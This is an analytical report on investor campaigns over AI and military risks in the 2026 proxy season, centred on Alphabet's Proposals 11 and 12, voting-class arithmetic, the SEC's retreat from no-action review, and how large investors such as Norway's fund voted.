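Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, led the filing of Proposal 11 for Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026. The filers wanted the board to publish a report on the risks from gaps in Alphabet's control over data in Google's services and cloud. The report would have covered how those gaps could lead Google's products to "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting in contexts of governmental overreach", and recommended ways to reduce the risk. The proposal would not have required Alphabet to drop any customer. The full text is in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

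Zevin made a mostly financial argument. It said Google's work for Israel's government under Project Nimbus might conflict with Google's own acceptable use rules, and that misuse by customers could lead to lawsuits, regulatory orders and damage to the company's reputation. Zevin also pointed to fines under European privacy law, which could reach about $16 billion for Alphabet, or 4% of its 2025 revenue.

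The two examples for which Zevin gave amounts are weaker. Both the €50 million fine in France and the $425 million jury award in the US concerned Google's own collection of users' data, so neither shows what a government customer's misuse of Google Cloud would cost. Even the larger amount is only about 0.1% of a year's revenue.

Zevin Asset Management made a better case about oversight in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), which it sent to other shareholders. It observed that Alphabet does not disclose how managers bring high-risk contracts to the board or what would prompt directors to intervene. It also noted that Google had replaced its pledge on weapons and surveillance with rules that give it much more discretion. But Zevin listed the Pentagon's Project Maven among Google's current high-risk customers, eight years after Google decided not to renew that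 contract.

Alphabet's board recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal. It said the company already had strong privacy and security controls, published data on government requests for user information, and had a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal and reputational risks. The board thought another report would be redundant and a poor use of resources.

Much of the board's reply concerned data on how often officials ask Google for somebody's emails, which do not show what an army does with the cloud storage it rents. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google could see misuse by such a customer and would step in. The board did not answer that. Three days after Alphabet sent the reply to shareholders, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified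 networks, where it would presumably be even harder for Google to check for misuse.

The dispute over Israel also affected the campaign. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, and its affiliate JLens, an investment adviser, objected that Zevin named only one government contract, Israel's. The proposal's text does name only that contract, but Zevin answered that the request covered every government and that it had campaigned on human rights in China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. ADL and JLens (2026) also reported that ISS and Glass Lewis had advised shareholders to vote against the proposal.

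According to Jessop, who covered the campaign for Reuters, 42 organisations and 14 individuals signed Zevin's letter to Alphabet. Together they managed $1.15 trillion in total assets, but their Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a much larger investor, announced shortly before the meeting that it would also vote for the proposal.

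The proposal received 744 million votes, or 6.0%. The shares behind those votes were worth roughly $270 billion at Alphabet's market value at the time.

### Support among the other shareholders

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares, which make up 45% of the company, carry none. Directors and executives own 92% of the Class B shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes.

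Alphabet does not publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates them by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. For Proposal 11, in millions of votes:

All votes cast = 12,370

Votes cast without Class B = 12,370 − 8,358 = 4,012

Support without Class B = 744 ÷ 4,012 = 18.5%

Support among Class A shareholders was at most 18.5%, which assumes that all Class B holders voted against Proposal 11. If some Class B holders did not vote, more of the votes against came from Class A, and Class A support was lower. It was also lower if any Class B holder voted for the proposal. The founders' votes made the defeat look worse, but the proposal would have failed easily without them.

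By the same arithmetic, Proposal 11 would have failed with 32.4% even if all 4,012 million of the other shareholders' votes had gone to it. A separate proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote also failed. It got 31.1%, so nearly all the outside shareholders who voted must have supported it.

Meta's founder has 60.8% of the company's votes. The proposal on AI data received 10.2% support overall, so if he voted against it and everyone else voted, support among the others was 10.2 ÷ 39.2, or 26%. Some of the others certainly did not vote, so the share was probably higher. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's meeting failed, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026).

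The founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under SEC rules, a company can generally exclude a repeat of a proposal that got less than 5% at its only recent vote, and the threshold rises after further votes. At Alphabet, a proposal with no Class B support needs about 15% of the other votes to reach 5% of the total. Proposal 11 narrowly cleared the 5% threshold.

### The proposal on board oversight

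Proposal 12, which asked Alphabet to make its audit committee responsible for AI risks, including risks to human rights, in the committee's charter, did not pass. A Canadian investor group, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. In October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters, where they had been since 2020. The group argued that poor oversight could lead to expensive lawsuits and reforms, and said that Microsoft, Cisco and others had already assigned AI oversight to a board committee.

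Alphabet's board replied that all its directors oversee AI together, and that the new Risk and Compliance Committee deals with AI risks "as needed". The board thought broad charters let committees adapt as risks change.

This proposal is close to what lawyers now advise boards to do. If shareholders sued over an AI failure, Alphabet could still cite the minutes of its full board in its defense, but the phrase "as needed" would help it less, especially since the new committee met only once in 2025.

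Only about 11.5% of the votes outside Class B went to Proposal 12. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that they may also worry that audit committees have too much to do. An investor could therefore want strong oversight of AI and still vote against the proposal.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that Proposal 12 influenced the company, since Alphabet created the new committee before the vote. This is unlikely because the proposal's final text was written after Alphabet created the committee in October 2025. The text criticizes charter changes made that same month.

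### The Nvidia proposal that never reached a vote

Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, made the most direct request about military revenue to Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. It asked for a report on why Nvidia makes military sales and how they are "expected to contribute to long-term shareholder value". The text appears on the website of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a group of faith-based and other investors (ICCR (2026)).

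Open MIC argued that military contracts often bring lower margins, more paperwork and a risk of lawsuits, and that some investors consider government work a low-value business. The argument usefully challenges the assumption that a defence contract must be good for shareholders. But Open MIC's evidence on margins was general industry data, which may not apply to a company that sells scarce chips to a very wide range of customers.

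Shareholders never voted on the request. PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, marks it "Omitted" in its *Report on the strategic rationale for engaging in military sales and contracts*. The four shareholder proposals on Nvidia's 2026 ballot concerned voting rules, religious employee groups, diversity policy and emissions, according to Boardroom Alpha's *NVDA 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

### How the SEC's withdrawal changed the process

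A company may leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot for certain reasons, such as that it concerns "ordinary business". Until 2025, companies usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 proxy season. Companies still had to notify the SEC when they left out a proposal, but most of these notices became "informational only", according to the law firm O'Melveny. The staff kept reviewing only cases in which a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law.

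Most companies were cautious about excluding shareholder proposals, although many investors had expected them to exclude far more. Gibson Dunn's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Developments* (2026) found that companies excluded 26% of the proposals they received, compared with 25% the year before. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) counted 22%, down from 24%. The number of proposals, however, fell from 802 to 640 in Gibson Dunn's count.

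Amazon's shareholders fared worse. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. SEC staff might have agreed to exclude some of those seven too, but they did not review them.

Shareholders can sue a company that excludes their proposal. Six sued in 2026, and half of the cases settled, according to Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform*. A federal court ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation, while another judge let UnitedHealth exclude one that would have micromanaged the company. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) describes both cases and concludes that well-resourced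 investors did relatively well. Small campaign groups often can't afford lawyers to argue over a single proposal, as New York's pension fund can.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has suggested that the staff will stay out of disputes over shareholder proposals for another season. Investor groups sued the agency in March, arguing that it had weakened shareholders' rights without following the proper procedure. The SEC is also expected to rewrite its rule on shareholder proposals, and some critics want it to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law.

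### Falling support for social proposals

AI proposals are also affected by a wider decline in investor support. Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2025 and 9.7% in 2026, according to Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*. None of these proposals won a majority in the first half of 2026.

Part of the decline comes from a growing number of proposals against diversity or climate policies, which averaged only 1.6% support. Without these, support rose slightly in 2026, from 14.3% to 15.2%. Mishra also mentions better disclosure by companies, more prescriptive proposals and some investors' fear of a political backlash. Low support is reassuring if companies already publish what investors need, but a company would be wrong to treat it as approval if investors are afraid to vote as they think best.

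### What large investors expect

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion fund, has not voted the same way on every AI proposal:

| Proposal | NBIM's vote |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, late 2025: assess its human-rights checks | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026: report on surveillance and targeting by governments | For |
| Palantir, June 2026: human-rights checks and impact assessment | For |

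NBIM's published reasons help to explain this. It opposes proposals that "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods", and proposals at companies without significant gaps in how they manage or report a risk. It gave the second reason for opposing a proposal for a report on external data used to develop AI, apparently the one at Alphabet. Microsoft had investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud and cut off some services before its shareholders voted, so NBIM may have thought the company was already dealing with the problem. The fund held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares in mid-2025, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*.

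Politics may also have influenced the votes. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) links the Palantir votes to pressure from the Norwegian public, who ultimately own the fund. A company cannot assume that such an investor considers only returns.

Other institutions have endorsed AI oversight in general terms. Mishra cites a 2024 statement on ethical AI from a coalition of investors with more than $8.5 trillion, and says many institutions want companies to follow international principles on accountability and transparency. An investor can sign such a statement without opposing any particular board, so its votes are better evidence of what it will insist on.

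The largest American asset managers could change these results. BlackRock had 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, or about 355 million, almost half the number cast for Proposal 11. The published totals do not show how it voted. But support outside Class B was at most 18.5%, so large funds probably voted most of the Alphabet shares they hold for ordinary savers against the proposal or did not vote them.

### The arguments over defence work

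Investors who favour defence work can point to Anthropic's loss of the Pentagon as a customer. A similar dispute could be far more expensive for a company like SpaceX, which relies much more on federal agencies. These investors might oppose even a report, because it could recommend checks that a military customer would refuse. Zevin is right that a report would not itself stop Alphabet from signing new contracts, but what the company does in response might.

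Open support for this view has been limited in the votes described here. JLens opposed a proposal for a report on defence products at GE Aerospace, one on human-rights checks at Intel, and Zevin's proposal at Alphabet. At Alphabet, though, it mainly complained of unfair treatment of Israel and did not base its opposition on lost defence revenue.

Investors on the other side think a customer nobody checks is the greater danger. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, told Nolan that failing to manage human-rights risks can have legal and operational consequences that reduce shareholder value. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad, a Muslim faith-based investment firm, worried that Alphabet would struggle to hire talented people who object to its military work. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither investor estimated the loss, and Google has so far coped with the departures over its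 Pentagon agreement.

A third group would leave the choice to management. Executives can see classified requirements, contract terms and technical limits that shareholders cannot, and an annual vote is a clumsy way to decide who may buy a product. This argument is strong against a proposal that would make a company drop a customer, but weaker against a request to explain how the board oversees such customers, because shareholders elect the directors and need some way to judge their work.

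### Private investors and Anthropic

Anthropic was still private during its dispute with the Pentagon, so its investors had no public ballot on the two usage limits.

The $65 billion that investors put into Anthropic that May does not show that they approved of the limits, since they may have disliked them and bought anyway because revenue was growing so fast. Amazon, a large investor, probably hurt Anthropic more than any vote on a shareholder proposal could have when it took its concerns about the company's new model to the White House in June. But nothing suggests that Amazon meant to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

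SEC rules require shareholders to own their shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so people who bought shares in the November offering will have to wait until November 2027 unless the rules change.
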